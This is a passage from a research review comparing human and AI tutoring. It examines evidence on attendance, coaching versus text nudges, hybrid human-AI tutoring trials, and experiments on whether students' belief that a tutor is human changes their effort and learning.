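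The tutor's relationship with students most likely affects their attendance and effort more than how much they learn from an hour of tutoring. The quiz raised attendance, and remote students missed more sessions. This would also explain why human tutors barely outperformed software in VanLehn's review, where attendance was rarely an issue. But this is an inference from a handful of studies, and the quiz trial measured attendance, not learning.

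### Which of these could software do?

| Function | What one should see if it matters | What software could supply | What may need a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Fewer absences when the student knows who will notice | Attendance records, reminders | Somebody he would have to answer to |
| Initiative | Largest gains among students who rarely ask for help | A chat that opens after a mistake or a long pause | An offer that is hard to ignore |
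| Reading mood and pace | Fewer abandoned problems among frustrated students | Changing course after short or slow replies | Noticing a student who types nothing |
| Encouragement | More attempts, and harder ones, after a failure | Warning that a problem is hard, pointing to past progress | Praise that he thinks somebody means |
| Care and belonging | Better attendance with a tutor he likes, for the same teaching | Friendly talk about his interests | Real fondness, or something truly in common |
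| Knowledge over months | Losses when tutors change, even with good notes | A record of every session | A shared history |
| Links to teachers and family | Better attendance and classwork after contact | Progress reports, translation | A sender whom parents and teachers trust |

The third column is mostly engineering, and developers have already built some of it. The last is much less certain. Mohr and colleagues wrote that accountability requires the presence of another human being, and supported this with studies in which human coaches outperformed automated emails and similar systems. In 2011, an automated system could send a reminder but couldn't hold a conversation about it. An LLM tutor with a memory could ask Ruben where he was on Thursday, listen to his excuse and bring it up again the following week. He might feel that he owed it an answer, or he might ignore it.

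## Do people keep students from missing sessions and dropping out better than automated contact does?

If students come partly because an adult expects them, tutored students should miss less and stay longer. But claims about "engagement" tend to merge three outcomes: missing a session, quitting tutoring while staying in school, and dropping out of school. A text message might get a student to a session without affecting whether they graduate. School studies mostly count absences, and college studies mostly count who is still enrolled. There is much less data on students who quit tutoring but stay in school.

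### Absence on tutoring days

The main evidence that tutoring brings students to school is a study by Lee and colleagues of 4,222 students who had city-funded tutoring in Washington, DC, in 2022–23. Students' absence rate was 1.2 percentage points lower on tutoring days, a 7% drop from the 17.2% rate on other days. The researchers compared each student's attendance on tutoring days with the same student's attendance on other days. They also adjusted for the date, since many students stay away just before Thanksgiving whether or not they have a tutor. They left out two providers that had no fixed schedule and chose from the students present that day, because including them would have made attendance look like a result of tutoring.

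For a student with three sessions a week, the effect is about 1.3 more days at school over the year, according to the Overdeck Family Foundation, an education funder. That is a small gain, given that 62% of the students had missed at least a tenth of the previous school year. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, covered the same research and noted that the students' test scores improved little.

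The average hides large differences between programmes:

| Programme feature | Fall in absences on tutoring days (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| During the school day | 1.9 |
| After school | 0.7 |
| One or two students per tutor | 3.8 |
| Three or four students per tutor | 0.7 |
| Three to five sessions a week | 2.1 |
| One or two sessions a week | 0.1 |

In programmes that combined school hours, very small groups and frequent sessions, absences fell by 5.5 points, or about six days a year. This fits the idea that students come for the tutor, because they get the most time with tutors in such programmes. But students were not randomly assigned to these programmes, and some results are odd. In elementary schools, absences fell more with one or two sessions a week (2.4 points) than with three to five (0.8). High-school students showed no effect overall, but absences were 11 points lower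 among those in the smallest groups. These inconsistencies suggest that some of the differences come from the particular providers and schools.

The method also measures only which days students come. If Ruben skips Friday instead of Thursday, it records an improvement although he misses just as many days. Over the whole year, tutored students were absent 1.8 points less than untutored students with similar records, which suggests they didn't just move their absences to other days. However, schools chose who got tutoring and may have picked students they expected to turn up. The data also didn't show whether students kept the same tutor, so the study can't test whether a relationship with the tutor brought them in.

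Randomised evidence on school attendance is mixed. Lee and colleagues cite a trial of Saga tutoring in Chicago that found no significant effect on absence, although the students learned much more maths. They also cite an Italian trial during the pandemic, in which online tutoring raised middle-school students' attendance at online classes by 10 points. The strongest result they cite is from a randomised trial of Check & Connect, a school mentoring programme that cut absences by 22.9% among students in grades 5 to 7. Such mentoring is expensive and doesn't necessarily raise achievement, but the trial is better evidence than the Washington study that a person can affect attendance, at least at that age.

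### Human tutors whom students had to ask for

After the pandemic, many American districts offered on-demand tutoring, which let students get help whenever they wanted it. The National Student Support Accelerator reports that most students never used it, and that students with the greatest academic need were often the least likely to. Better communication with families and students raised use, but the vast majority still didn't sign up. Loeb and Robinson describe similar problems with tutoring outside school hours, where attendance depends on transport and family schedules.

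This is much like what happened with Khanmigo and the Maryland assistant, except that the tutors were human. Having a human tutor available is therefore not enough to get students to come. On-demand tutoring usually lacks both a fixed time and a tutor who knows the student, so we can't tell from its low use what was missing.

The Washington results suggest that the fixed time matters. Among elementary-school students, absences fell by 2.0 points when tutoring took place during the school day and by 0.7 points when it took place afterwards. Both groups had tutors, but students tutored during the day don't need a lift home afterwards or have to miss sessions to look after younger siblings. Some of the attendance that programmes credit to the student's relationship with the tutor is probably due to the timetable. A trial comparing daily sessions with a human tutor to a login for an AI tutor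 couldn't separate the effect of the tutor from the effect of the timetable.

### Coaches who phone

College coaching offers a cleaner test of human contact, because coaches don't teach the subject. *The Effects of Student Coaching* (Bettinger and Baker, 2013) analysed data from InsideTrack, a company that colleges hire to keep students enrolled. To prove itself to new clients, the company divided each college's list of students into two similar groups, and a coin toss decided which group got coaches. Across 17 of these lotteries at eight institutions, 8,049 students got a coach and 5,506 didn't.

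The students were about 31 years old on average, and many were fitting courses around jobs and children. Coaches contacted them by phone, email and text over two semesters, usually to discuss study skills and how to plan their time, money and work schedules. Nearly all (98%) had at least one contact, and 77% had five or more.

| Time since coaching began | Still enrolled without a coach | Added by offering a coach |
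|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 58.0% | 5.2 points |
| 12 months | 43.5% | 5.3 points |
| 18 months | 28.6% | 4.3 points |
| 24 months | 24.2% | 3.4 points |

The estimates include students who ignored their coach. The difference shrank but persisted for a year after the calls stopped. InsideTrack charged about $500 per student per semester, so a college paid roughly $19,000 for each additional student still enrolled after a year.

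InsideTrack supplied the study's data and had an interest in the result, although Bettinger and Baker found no sign of tampering. Students who transferred to another college counted as having left. Graduation rose by 4 percentage points from a base of 31%, but this was only marginally significant and came from three lotteries. Social Programs That Work, a site that reviews trials of social programmes, notes that five lotteries were old enough to have graduation data and that the study doesn't explain why two are missing. Still, the effect on enrolment after a year was positive in 15 of the 17 lotteries, so it doesn't depend on one unusual college.

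The study compared coached students with students who got no extra contact, so it can't show whether regular text messages would have done as well.

### Coaches against text messages

Oreopoulos and Petronijevic (2018), in *Student Coaching*, tested this at the University of Toronto by randomly assigning students in first-year economics courses to different kinds of support. One group of 1,311 spent an hour or more on an online exercise about their goals and how to study. Another 2,024 did the same exercise and were offered messages all year with study advice, information about campus services and encouragement. Only 24 students were offered a personal coach, and 17 accepted. The control group of 1,820 took a personality test.

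Four older undergraduates coached four or five students each. They met students in person or talked to them online, checked in regularly and remembered each one's problems. Coached students' average course grade rose by 4.9 points out of 100, and their grade point average by about 0.35 SD. The gain was larger in the second semester, perhaps because students had come to trust their coaches. Neither the exercise nor the messages had a detectable effect on grades, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.06 SD.

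The messages weren't fully automated, since students could reply and staff usually answered within an hour. About a quarter of students replied by text. Oreopoulos and Petronijevic think the important difference was that coaches started conversations and kept asking, whereas students who got messages had to bring up their problems themselves. That fits what happened with on-demand tutoring, where a person was also available but students had to ask for help.

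The coaching result is uncertain, however. With 24 students, the 95% confidence interval for the gain in grades runs from about 1 to 9 points. At $20 an hour, coaching 17 students would also have cost over $13,000, compared with about $1,200 for messaging more than 1,500 students.

*The Remarkable Unresponsiveness of College Students to Nudging* (Oreopoulos and Petronijevic, 2020), a much larger follow-up, combined experiments on nearly 20,000 Toronto students over five years. The experiments tested online coaching alone and combined with one-way texts, two-way texting with an experienced older student, or regular face-to-face meetings. None of these versions significantly improved grades or persistence, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.08 SD. That limit probably tells us more about the online and text versions than about face-to-face meetings, which are much harder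 to offer to thousands of students. But it makes the 0.35 SD from the first trial look more like a reason to repeat that trial on a larger scale than a reliable estimate.

Coached students studied about two hours more a week and felt less stressed and better supported. But they still studied four to five hours less than they intended, and coaching didn't narrow that gap. Around the seventh week, after their first midterm results, many also lowered their grade expectations. A coach who calls then might do more good than one who sends general encouragement in September, though the experiments didn't test this. The abstract of the published version, *The Promises and Pitfalls of Using (Mostly) Low-Touch Coaching Interventions* (Oreopoulos and Petronijevic, 2023), mentions the gain in study time but not in well-being.

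Much more intensive programmes can have large effects. Oreopoulos and Petronijevic cite ASAP, a programme at the City University of New York that doubled graduation rates and had similarly large effects on persistence in Ohio. But ASAP combined compulsory tutoring and regular counselling with full-time enrolment, free transport passes and money for textbooks, so its success can't be credited to human contact alone.

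### What a chatbot can change

The newest randomised evidence on automated contact is *Let's Chat*, a study of 2,483 Georgia State University students in two large online courses, American government and microeconomics. Half got two or three texts a week, about 40 over the semester. The texts listed upcoming work and missed assignments and encouraged students to ask for help. Students could text back at any hour. The chatbot chose its replies from a bank of prepared answers. When it found no match, it passed the question to a teaching assistant, who also checked its other replies every day. About half of the students who got the texts wrote back at least once, and only 3% to 4% opted out.

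Students who got the texts were 4 percentage points more likely to earn an A or B, from a base of 61%. They were also 2 points more likely to attend the university's tutoring sessions. Few students in either course used those sessions, so this was a large relative increase, but the researchers calculated that it accounted for less than a fifth of the improvement in grades. In microeconomics, women's final grades rose by 7 points and they were less likely to drop the course, while men showed no effect.

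The effect on dropping out was weaker. Across both courses, the chatbot did not significantly reduce the share of students who dropped out, or the share who got a D, failed or withdrew. The 2023 version of *Let's Chat* reported that fewer students dropped the course, but the larger 2026 analysis did not find this overall. The texts also didn't improve students' grades in their other courses or make them more likely to take another course in the subject the next term. The texts seem to have helped students do the specific things mentioned in them without changing how students studied in general.

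Both groups already got reminder emails from their instructors and texts from a university-wide chatbot about registration and financial aid. The 4-point gain is therefore what course-specific texts added to this frequent contact. Earlier trials at the university found that chatbots helped students enrol after being admitted, clear holds on their registration and reapply for aid. These are one-time tasks with deadlines, whereas passing a course takes months of work.

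This distinction may explain why texts worked in Georgia but not in Toronto. Page, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *Conditions Under Which College Students Can Be Responsive to Text-Based Nudging*, propose that messages work best when they come from a sender students trust, use data to reach the students they apply to, and concern specific tasks students must do. The Georgia State texts met all three conditions, since they came from the course and mentioned the student's own missing work. The Toronto messages mostly gave general advice. The two experiments also differed in courses and students, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

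Who sends a message may matter even when there is no conversation. *Let's Chat* cites a study in which professors' emails about students' progress raised the grades and graduation rates of students from underrepresented minorities. The emails took far less time than coaching, but the sender would see the student's next assignment.

A trial in Chicago also shows that adding a person doesn't always improve attendance. *Supporting Student Engagement During Remote Learning* (Bhatt, Guryan and colleagues, 2026) found that weekly texts made students more likely to pass a summer maths course. In a separate experiment, adding an instructional aide to the class didn't change how many days students missed or how much they used Khan Academy. Those students did get better maths grades the following year, so the aides may have helped in ways other than improving attendance.

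### The missing comparison

No trial appears to have given some students a human tutor and others an LLM tutor for a year and counted how many stopped coming or left their course. The National Student Support Accelerator's summary of research since the pandemic includes no such comparison.

The existing trials are only a rough guide to whether human tutors would keep more students than an LLM tutor would. InsideTrack's coaches kept more students enrolled, but they were helping adults organise college around the rest of their lives, and InsideTrack itself provided the data. Georgia State's chatbot could tell a student that an assignment was missing but couldn't discuss why. An LLM tutor could discuss the reason and ask again the following week, as the Toronto coaches did, for thousands of students at little extra cost. However, nobody has yet shown that students would keep answering it.

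## What changes when a person is added to an AI tutor?

Several research teams have run the kind of trial that was missing for Khanmigo, in which all students use the same tutoring software and only some also work with a person. If that person doesn't teach, most of the difference between the groups should come from relational functions. But in most of these studies the person also explains the subject, and few of the researchers assigned students at random.

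### Helpers who left the teaching to the software

Robinson and colleagues came closest to isolating the relational functions, in two randomised trials of an AI platform that teaches reading. One took place at five after-school sites with children in grades 1 to 5, of whom 84 got a helper from the programme's staff and 90 worked alone. The other took place during the school day at two schools, with children in grades 1 to 3. Because the schools had few helpers, only 36 children got one and 145 worked alone. These helpers were middle-school students who did well in English and had a free period.

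Each helper looked after two to five children. Helpers encouraged them, fixed technical problems and set rules for the group, but left the reading lesson to the platform. A half-hour session started with a ten-minute check-in and ended with a few minutes of reflection, which left about 15 minutes for reading. Children without a helper had the full 30 minutes. To produce a net benefit, the helpers therefore had to make up for the loss of about half the reading time.

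Children without a helper hardly used the platform. Both programmes planned at least two sessions a week, but only 61% of these children in the after-school trial and 53% in the school-day trial ever used it, and those who did tended to be the higher achievers. Average use across all the children and weeks was 2.2 minutes a week in the after-school trial and 5.2 in the school-day trial, and the provider says children usually start to benefit at around 30. These averages are low mainly because the average child used the platform in only about four weeks of programmes that ran for 14 to 31. In the weeks when they used it, children averaged 13 and 26 minutes, respectively.

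Helpers added 1.0 minute a week in the after-school trial, a marginally significant gain, and 4.4 minutes in the school-day trial. Children with a helper read 71% and 80% more stories, respectively, but from a base of only 0.28 and 1.14 stories a week. Helpers did not raise the share of children who ever used the platform, and reading scores did not improve in either trial.

There was little reason to expect a gain in reading scores. Over the whole programme, the extra practice came to about 22 minutes per child after school and 98 minutes during the school day. At the average rate that Eames and colleagues found for maths practice on Khan Academy, 98 minutes would raise scores by less than 0.01 SD. The school-day trial was also too small to reliably detect an effect below roughly 0.4 SD. The lack of a gain is therefore almost no evidence about whether helpers would raise scores if children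 read for the recommended half hour.

The helpers look better when reading time is measured against the time available. If every school-day session went ahead as planned, children with a helper spent about a third of their platform time reading, and children without one spent less than a tenth. The helpers were still in middle school, which fits the evidence from health coaching that the person who follows up doesn't need to be an expert.

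But the school seems to have mattered more than the helper. Children without a helper averaged 18 minutes a week at one school and 3 at the other, a gap more than three times the average effect of a helper. The first school's average comes from only 13 children, but staff there may have made sure the sessions happened.

### Tutors who visit by video

A group centred on Carnegie Mellon University has tried a more capable kind of helper. While a maths class practises on software, university students join by video call and move from student to student, offering encouragement and explaining the maths. The software is MATHia (formerly Cognitive Tutor) or one of two commercial practice platforms, IXL and i-Ready. The researchers call all three AI tutors, but the programs work more like an ITS than an LLM tutor.

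*Improving Student Learning with Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring* (Thomas, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports on adding human tutors to AI tutoring software in three low-income middle schools, without random assignment. The most informative study was at a Pennsylvania school, where administrators split 125 seventh-graders using IXL into two groups. In the autumn, teachers of other subjects supervised both groups. From January, a maths teacher supervised one group instead, and from April remote tutors joined her, each working with about four students.

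| Minutes per week on IXL | Autumn | Early spring | Late spring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group supervised by teachers of other subjects all year | 18.6 | 16.2 | 6.1 |
| Group that got extra help | 23.5 | 37.2 (maths teacher) | 30.7 (maths teacher and remote tutors) |

Practice in the second group fell when the tutors arrived, and the tutors look effective only because practice in the other group collapsed in late spring. Relative to that group, the maths teacher added about 16 minutes of practice a week and the tutors about 4 more. The 4-minute estimate assumes that practice in the second group would have fallen as much as it did in the other group without tutors, which is doubtful for a class that already had a maths teacher in the room. Thomas and colleagues found no significant extra effect of the tutors on questions answered or skills mastered.

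Stronger students gained most from the maths teacher, and weaker students gained most from the tutors. Stronger students are more likely to ask a teacher for help, whereas the tutors went round everybody in turn. Thomas and colleagues offer three guesses about why weaker students gained more from the tutors: the tutors may have stayed longer with them, the students may have worked harder because they knew a tutor was coming, or they may have needed the relationship more. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

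The other two schools had no comparison group. In California, weekly practice on i-Ready rose from 24 to 33 minutes when tutors joined for three weeks at the end of the year. Students at or above grade level passed fewer lessons than before, perhaps because the tutors interrupted them. At a Pennsylvania charter school, 75 boys completed more MATHia lessons per hour after the number of tutors per class doubled, but the sessions also became twice as long.

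*Human Tutoring Improves the Impact of AI Tutor Use on Learning Outcomes* (Gurung, Lin and colleagues, 2025) followed the i-Ready version for a whole year. It compared about 360 seventh-graders who had remote tutors every Monday with about 320 similar students from the same school the year before, who had only the software. Each tutored student got five to eight minutes of a tutor's time per session. Tutored students advanced 0.36 of a grade level more in the software over the year. They started slightly behind, so they finished about 0.24 of a grade ahead on the same estimates. The two groups did not differ on the state test. The paper notes that most students began the year about two grades behind, and that a seventh-grade test has few questions at the level where they were improving.

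At the start of the year, tutored students spent about a fifth more time on i-Ready than the previous year's students. This lead shrank every month and averaged 1.3 minutes a week over the whole year. The researchers suggest that the novelty may have worn off, that the lessons may have become harder, or that students may have learned to disengage while the tutor was in another student's video room.

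At about $700 per student, tutors would be a very expensive way to buy extra practice, so the case for them depends on whether they make each hour of practice more useful. The evidence that they do is correlational. Among tutored students, each additional 3.3 hours on i-Ready was associated with a state test score 0.28 SD higher, compared with 0.06 SD among students without tutors. That is nearly 0.09 SD per hour for tutored students, ten times the rate that Eames and colleagues found in the most efficient Khan Academy classrooms. Students who practise more also differ in other ways, which probably explains much of the figure.

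### What happens during a visit

Borchers, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Brief but Impactful*, matched recordings of 17 tutors' video visits with MATHia's log of every step that 191 seventh- and eighth-graders completed, to study the visits minute by minute. During a visit, students completed 61% more steps per minute. Otherwise their pace dropped by about 2% with each minute of the session, and after a visit this decline levelled off. Staying longer added little, as a ten-minute visit went with a pace 41% above normal and a twenty-minute visit with 48%. Visits late in the session gave a bigger boost than early ones.

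The 61% is probably too high. The tutors had instructions to go first to idle students, whose pace could hardly get any slower. The analysis also left out visits after which the student did nothing in MATHia within a minute, about a quarter of the total. Allowing five minutes gave similar results but still left out visits that led to no work in that time. Telling a student the next step also speeds him up whether or not he learns anything, and the study didn't test learning.

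The researchers then compared what tutors said in the visits with the largest and smallest boosts. In the visits with the largest boosts, tutors broke the problem into small steps, rewrote the equation more clearly and gave the student a next step, such as "Finish isolating x". In the visits with the smallest boosts, they checked the sound, said only "Excellent", or named a method without explaining it.

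This apparent evidence that teaching matters more than company comes from steps per minute, a measure that is better at capturing the benefits of teaching. If a tutor tells a student to subtract 84 from both sides, the student completes a step immediately. If she asks how his weekend was, the benefit might be that he turns up next week, which nobody measured.

### Tutors who come and tutors who wait

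Human tutors can also either check on students unprompted or wait for students to ask for help. In *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles*, Gurung, Thomas and colleagues (2026) divided 635 students in grades 5 to 8 at one school between these two kinds of tutoring. In the autumn, all the students practised on IXL without tutors. In the spring, remote tutors joined them twice a week. Students who had scored below their grade's median on the previous state test got a tutor who checked on them for about seven and a half minutes a session. Students at or above the median could call on a tutor who was responsible for about ten students and spent one to three minutes with each.

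Students just below the median are much like students just above it, so comparing them comes close to a randomised experiment. In this comparison, the two kinds of tutoring did about equally well, but the margin of error was wide.

The study's larger claims compare spring with autumn, and no group went without tutors in the spring. Among the 287 students closest to the median, practice time rose by 25% and the number of skills mastered by 36%. Their growth on MAP, a standardised test, rose from about 1.3 times the national norm in autumn to about 1.9 times in spring. Among all students with scores, the improvement in growth was less than half as large and no longer significant.

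The test gains were also uneven across grades. Between winter and spring, fifth-graders' average score rose by 13 points, compared with a typical 4, and eighth-graders' rose by 7, compared with a typical 3. Sixth- and seventh-graders received the same tutoring but gained 3 points, close to the norm for their grades. Gurung and colleagues describe the effect as consistent across grades because grade explained only 3% to 4% of the variation between students. But if tutors were the whole explanation, gains relative to the norm should have been more even across grades.

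Practice time is more direct evidence of what the tutors supplied. Near the median, students who had to ask for a tutor practised about 1.4 hours more over ten weeks than they had in the autumn. Students whom tutors visited practised about 1.3 hours more, although they got several times as much attention. Perhaps stronger students work longer just because somebody is there, or something else changed in the spring. Relationships built over months also can't explain much of the gains, because students were in different video rooms each time, often with a different tutor.

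### When the person leads and the AI advises

*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested the reverse, adding an AI to human tutors. In the trial, 783 tutors employed by FEV Tutor, a company that tutors by typed chat, taught maths to 1,013 students in grades 3 to 6. The platform matched each student with whichever tutor was free, so the researchers randomised tutors instead of students. About half the tutors got a button that suggested three replies when a student made a mistake. They could edit a suggestion, ask for another teaching strategy or ignore the tool.

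Students passed the short quiz on the session's topic 66% of the time when their tutor had the tool and 62% when the tutor didn't. Among students of the company's lowest-rated tutors, the pass rate rose from 56% to 65%, and among students of the least experienced tutors, it rose from 61% to 68%. The tool brought weaker tutors roughly up to the level of stronger ones and cost about $20 per tutor per year.

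Tutors with the tool were about 10% more likely to ask students to explain their thinking and about 10% less likely to give generic praise. The SCALE Initiative's *Research Notes* report the first figure as ten percentage points, but it must be a relative change, since such requests made up only 3% of tutors' messages. Students in both groups rated how much their tutor cared about their maths at about 4.3 out of 5. Tutors with the tool therefore didn't seem colder despite praising less, which is another reason to doubt that generic praise does much.

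The trial found no significant gain on the end-of-year maths test. This is weak evidence against the tool, because the trial lasted only seven weeks and most students switched between tutors who had the tool and tutors who didn't. Wang and colleagues estimate that a full year might add 0.024 SD.

*When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (Langreo, 2026), an Education Week article, summarises the Stanford brief as finding that human oversight of AI tutors improves engagement but not achievement, and that AI tools for human tutors have the strongest results. The contrast is partly due to the tests the researchers used. Tutor CoPilot raised scores on a quiz taken during the session but not on end-of-year tests, and Robinson and colleagues found no gains on an end-of-year reading test.

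Tutor CoPilot also can't show what a person adds, because a person led every session. It shows that AI can improve how a tutor teaches without changing how students see the tutor.

### Prompting, watching, company or teaching?

| Study | What the person did | Comparison students | Extra practice per week | Result on an outside test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson and colleagues, after school | Encouraged, fixed problems | Randomly chosen group without a helper | 1.0 minute | No gain |
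| Robinson and colleagues, school day | Encouraged, fixed problems | Randomly chosen group without a helper | 4.4 minutes | No gain |
| Thomas and colleagues, IXL school | Encouraged and taught | Group chosen by administrators | About 4 minutes | Not reported |
| Gurung and colleagues, i-Ready | Encouraged and taught | Previous year's students | 1.3 minutes | No overall gain |
| Gurung and colleagues, IXL | Encouraged and taught | Same students in the autumn | About 8 minutes | Faster growth, uneven across grades |

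Every row shows some extra practice, but the cause is much harder to identify because most of these studies combine reminders, someone watching, company and instruction in one visit. Suppose a tutor appears in Ruben's video room, says hello, sees that he has typed nothing for five minutes and shows him why 9z + 1 isn't 10z. If he then works faster, it could be because she reminded him to start, because she was watching, because he liked the company or because he finally understood the algebra.

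The Pennsylvania school offers a partial test, because both groups had an adult in the room. Practice rose by about 16 minutes a week when that adult was a maths teacher, so supervision alone does not explain the increase. A maths teacher can explain the maths, but she may also know what the students are supposed to be doing and grade them on it, so they may have felt more accountable to her than to a history teacher.

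Robinson and colleagues took teaching out of the helper's job, and children still used the platform more. This is the best evidence that a person adds something besides instruction. It doesn't show that the relationship with the helper caused the increase, because the helpers also fixed technical problems and kept order in the group. A six-year-old who can't log in needs help with that more than encouragement, and a better-designed program could solve the problem without a person.

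Researchers can separate these functions by changing one at a time. Thomas and colleagues cite a short study by Holstein, McLaren and Aleven (2018), who gave classroom teachers live information about which students were struggling with the software. The teachers gave more attention to the students who knew least and less to those who usually ask for help, and learning gains tripled. They could already teach, so the improvement came from knowing whom to help, a form of noticing that software supplied.

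In a year-long randomised trial that Bhatt and colleagues published in 2024, a tutor taught two of four students in person while the other two practised on software, and the pairs swapped on alternate days, according to Gurung and colleagues. Students gained 0.23 SD on the state test, close to the 0.26 SD in earlier trials of daily tutoring, and the programme cost about 30% less. The software may have taught as well as the tutor, or it may have helped that the tutor was presumably still in the room on software days and that students knew she would teach them at the next session. To find out which mattered, researchers would need another group that used the software on those days without her there.

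## Does it matter whether the student believes the tutor is a person?

When a person joins an AI tutor, students get extra help and also know that somebody is there. In label experiments, researchers separate these two effects by giving all students the same tutoring but telling some that it comes from a person and others that it comes from an AI. Because the help is the same, any difference in how the two groups respond should come from what they believe.

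Whether the student believes the tutor is a person matters for judging how much of tutoring software can take over. Suppose Ruben tries harder on his equations because he thinks a person will notice. Even if an LLM tutor wrote exactly what his human tutor would write, he would stop making that extra effort once he knew it was an LLM.

Label experiments are easy to confuse with other comparisons of human and AI tutors:

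| Design | Help the groups get | What the groups believe | What a difference in results reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label experiment | The same | Different | The belief |
| Hidden source | Different | The same | The quality of the help |
| Open comparison | Different | Different | Both, mixed together |

In the Cambridge experiment comparing a teacher, an AI tutor and a search engine, students knew which one they were using. Those with the teacher may have felt less stressed because she gave better hints, because they knew she was a person, or both.

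### One tutor under two names

In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, Vu, Shi and Hsu tested the effect of labeling a tutor as human or AI in live tutoring. They gave 27 students from introductory computer science courses two half-hour sessions each by text chat. The students read short pieces of Python code and explained in plain English what the code did. The researchers told them that one tutor was human and the other was an AI, and varied which came first, but one researcher with teaching experience typed all the messages. To explain why the AI replied as slowly as a person types, they told students that its replies were delayed to give them time to think.

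The tutor followed a common script with standard greetings, hints that started vague and became more explicit, and praise for solving a problem without help. After each session, the students rated the tutor on the three needs in self-determination theory and on how much they enjoyed working with it.

| Median rating (maximum possible) | "Human" tutor | "AI" tutor | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for autonomy (36) | 29 | 27 | 0.079 |
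| Competence (12) | 10 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Relatedness (24) | 19 | 16 | 0.038 |
| Enjoyment (12) | 11 | 10 | 0.048 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the label had no effect. Researchers usually accept a result below 0.05, but running four tests makes it more likely that at least one will fall below that threshold by chance. Vu, Shi and Hsu therefore divided the threshold by four, to 0.0125, and none of the differences met it. With 27 students, a real effect of moderate size could easily miss that threshold, so the ratings alone don't settle whether the label has an effect.

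The interviews make an effect on relatedness more believable. Much of the gap in that rating came from two statements, "I really liked the tutor" and "The tutor cares about me". Eleven students doubted that an AI could offer real care or connection, though they differed on how much this bothered them. One objected when the supposed AI typed "haha", because he knew it wasn't laughing. Others took the encouragement at face value, and one said the AI's compliments had made her feel she could succeed. Overall, students were about equally positive about the two tutors, and 13 said the feedback felt similar.

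Knowing that a person was there had mixed effects on effort. Four students said the human tutor motivated them more. Five felt more pressure or anxiety with the human, and some of them worked harder because of the pressure. One held back questions to avoid overwhelming the human tutor, but was comfortable sending the AI several messages at once.

Some students also wrote differently to the human and AI tutors. Nine were chattier with the human, and seven gave the AI more detail because they expected the human to work out what they meant. Three did the reverse, tidying their thoughts for the human and leaving the AI to make sense of them. This could affect learning, because putting a question into words is useful practice, but the study didn't measure learning.

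Believing that the tutor was a person also raised students' expectations. One student opened the "human" session with a joke, "o captain my captain", and the tutor stuck to the script. The student found this frustrating, but less so when imagining that the tutor was an AI.

The study has weaknesses that could bias the result in either direction. The researchers never checked whether students believed the labels, and several students said the human tutor sounded like an AI, which would shrink any difference. For the first ten students, the tutor knew which role they were playing and might have been warmer as the human. From the eleventh student on, a neutral account name hid the role from the tutor, and the chat logs showed no clear change in the tutor's behaviour. Nine students also noted that the two sessions had different problems, so a tutor could seem better because the questions were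 easier.

### Students' feelings change more than their results

Other studies also found that an AI label makes help seem less warm. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* summarises several of them. Nazaretsky and colleagues (2026) had students rate feedback from humans and from an AI, then revealed which was which. Ratings of the AI's feedback fell, especially for genuineness. Rubin and colleagues (2025) and Yin and colleagues (2024) found that people rate identical messages as less empathic and supportive when they think an AI wrote them. Suspecting that an AI was involved had a similar effect.

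The evidence on trust is less consistent. Ruwe and Mayweg-Paus found that students considered the source of feedback more trustworthy, and particularly more expert, when it was labeled as AI. Abendschein and colleagues found that students rated a grader higher on competence, trustworthiness and goodwill when it was labeled as human. So students tend to see an AI as less caring, but they don't consistently see it as less knowledgeable.

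The largest test of whether this belief affects performance was done well before LLMs. Lipnevich and Smith (2008), in *Response to Assessment Feedback*, studied 464 college students who wrote an essay for a psychology course and revised it a week later. Some got only general encouragement to reread it. The others got detailed comments, which they believed came either from their instructor or from a computer. Everyone in this second group actually got a mixture of automatic comments on language and human comments on content.

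The revised essays averaged 74.7 out of 100 when students received neither a grade nor detailed comments. With detailed comments and no grade, they averaged 82.7 when students thought the instructor had written the comments and 80.9 when they thought a computer had. Across all versions of the experiment, the supposed source made no significant difference to scores, although students rated comments they attributed to the instructor as more accurate and helpful.

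The two sets of comments differed slightly. The "instructor" used students' first names and wrote "I still see room for improvement", while the "computer" wrote that "the data indicate" room for improvement. This should have favoured the instructor, so the small difference in scores is fairly strong evidence that detailed comments work whoever students think wrote them. But the essay counted towards these students' course grade and they had a scheduled session in which to revise it, so they didn't need a person to make them start.

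In a follow-up study, some students who thought their feedback came from a computer discounted its praise because they assumed it praised everyone. That may be a bigger problem for LLM tutors, which praise students often.

### When belief in a person did improve learning

A series of small experiments at Stanford found a much larger effect. In *The Mere Belief of Social Interaction Improves Learning* (Okita, Bailenson and Schwartz, 2007), 35 college students read a page about how the body produces a fever. Each student played a board game with a woman working for the researchers, then put on a virtual-reality headset and saw a character across a table. Half were told that the woman controlled the character, and half that a computer did. All the students read nine questions aloud to the character, such as why hands and feet get cold during a fever, and heard the same recorded answers.

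On a later test, students who believed they had talked to the woman averaged 1.2 points out of 2 per question, compared with 0.98 for the others. The gap was the same on questions the character had never answered. It was about two-thirds of a standard deviation, a very large effect for a change in what students were told.

The first experiment was flawed because the character looked and sounded like the woman only for the students who thought she was controlling it. Okita, Bailenson and Schwartz removed that difference in a second experiment with 37 students and found a stronger effect (*Learning from Avatars and Agents in Virtual Reality Environments*).

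They then asked 19 more students to read the questions silently while believing that the woman was there. These students did well on facts, but they didn't gain the deeper understanding needed to explain, for example, why a dry nose might mean that a dog has a fever. Okita and colleagues concluded that students benefited from believing that they were doing something with another person, and that listening to her was not enough. Readings from skin sensors fit this explanation, since students became more alert while reading a question aloud to the supposed person, but those who read silently did not.

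These results are not a reliable estimate of what a human tutor adds over a school year. The samples were small, the researchers compared a later group of silent readers with earlier groups, and the advantage shrank within a single session. Okita and colleagues suggest that it shrank because the recorded replies became repetitive and students stopped believing the tutor was a person.

The label mattered much more in virtual reality than it did for the essays, possibly because the students in virtual reality had just met the woman and were speaking to her live, so they might have cared about how they came across. The essay students were reading comments that somebody had already written. If this is right, belief in a person matters most when that person will see what the student does next, as the theory of supportive accountability would predict. No experiment here tested that explanation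 directly, and the difference could also be due to chance in the smaller studies.

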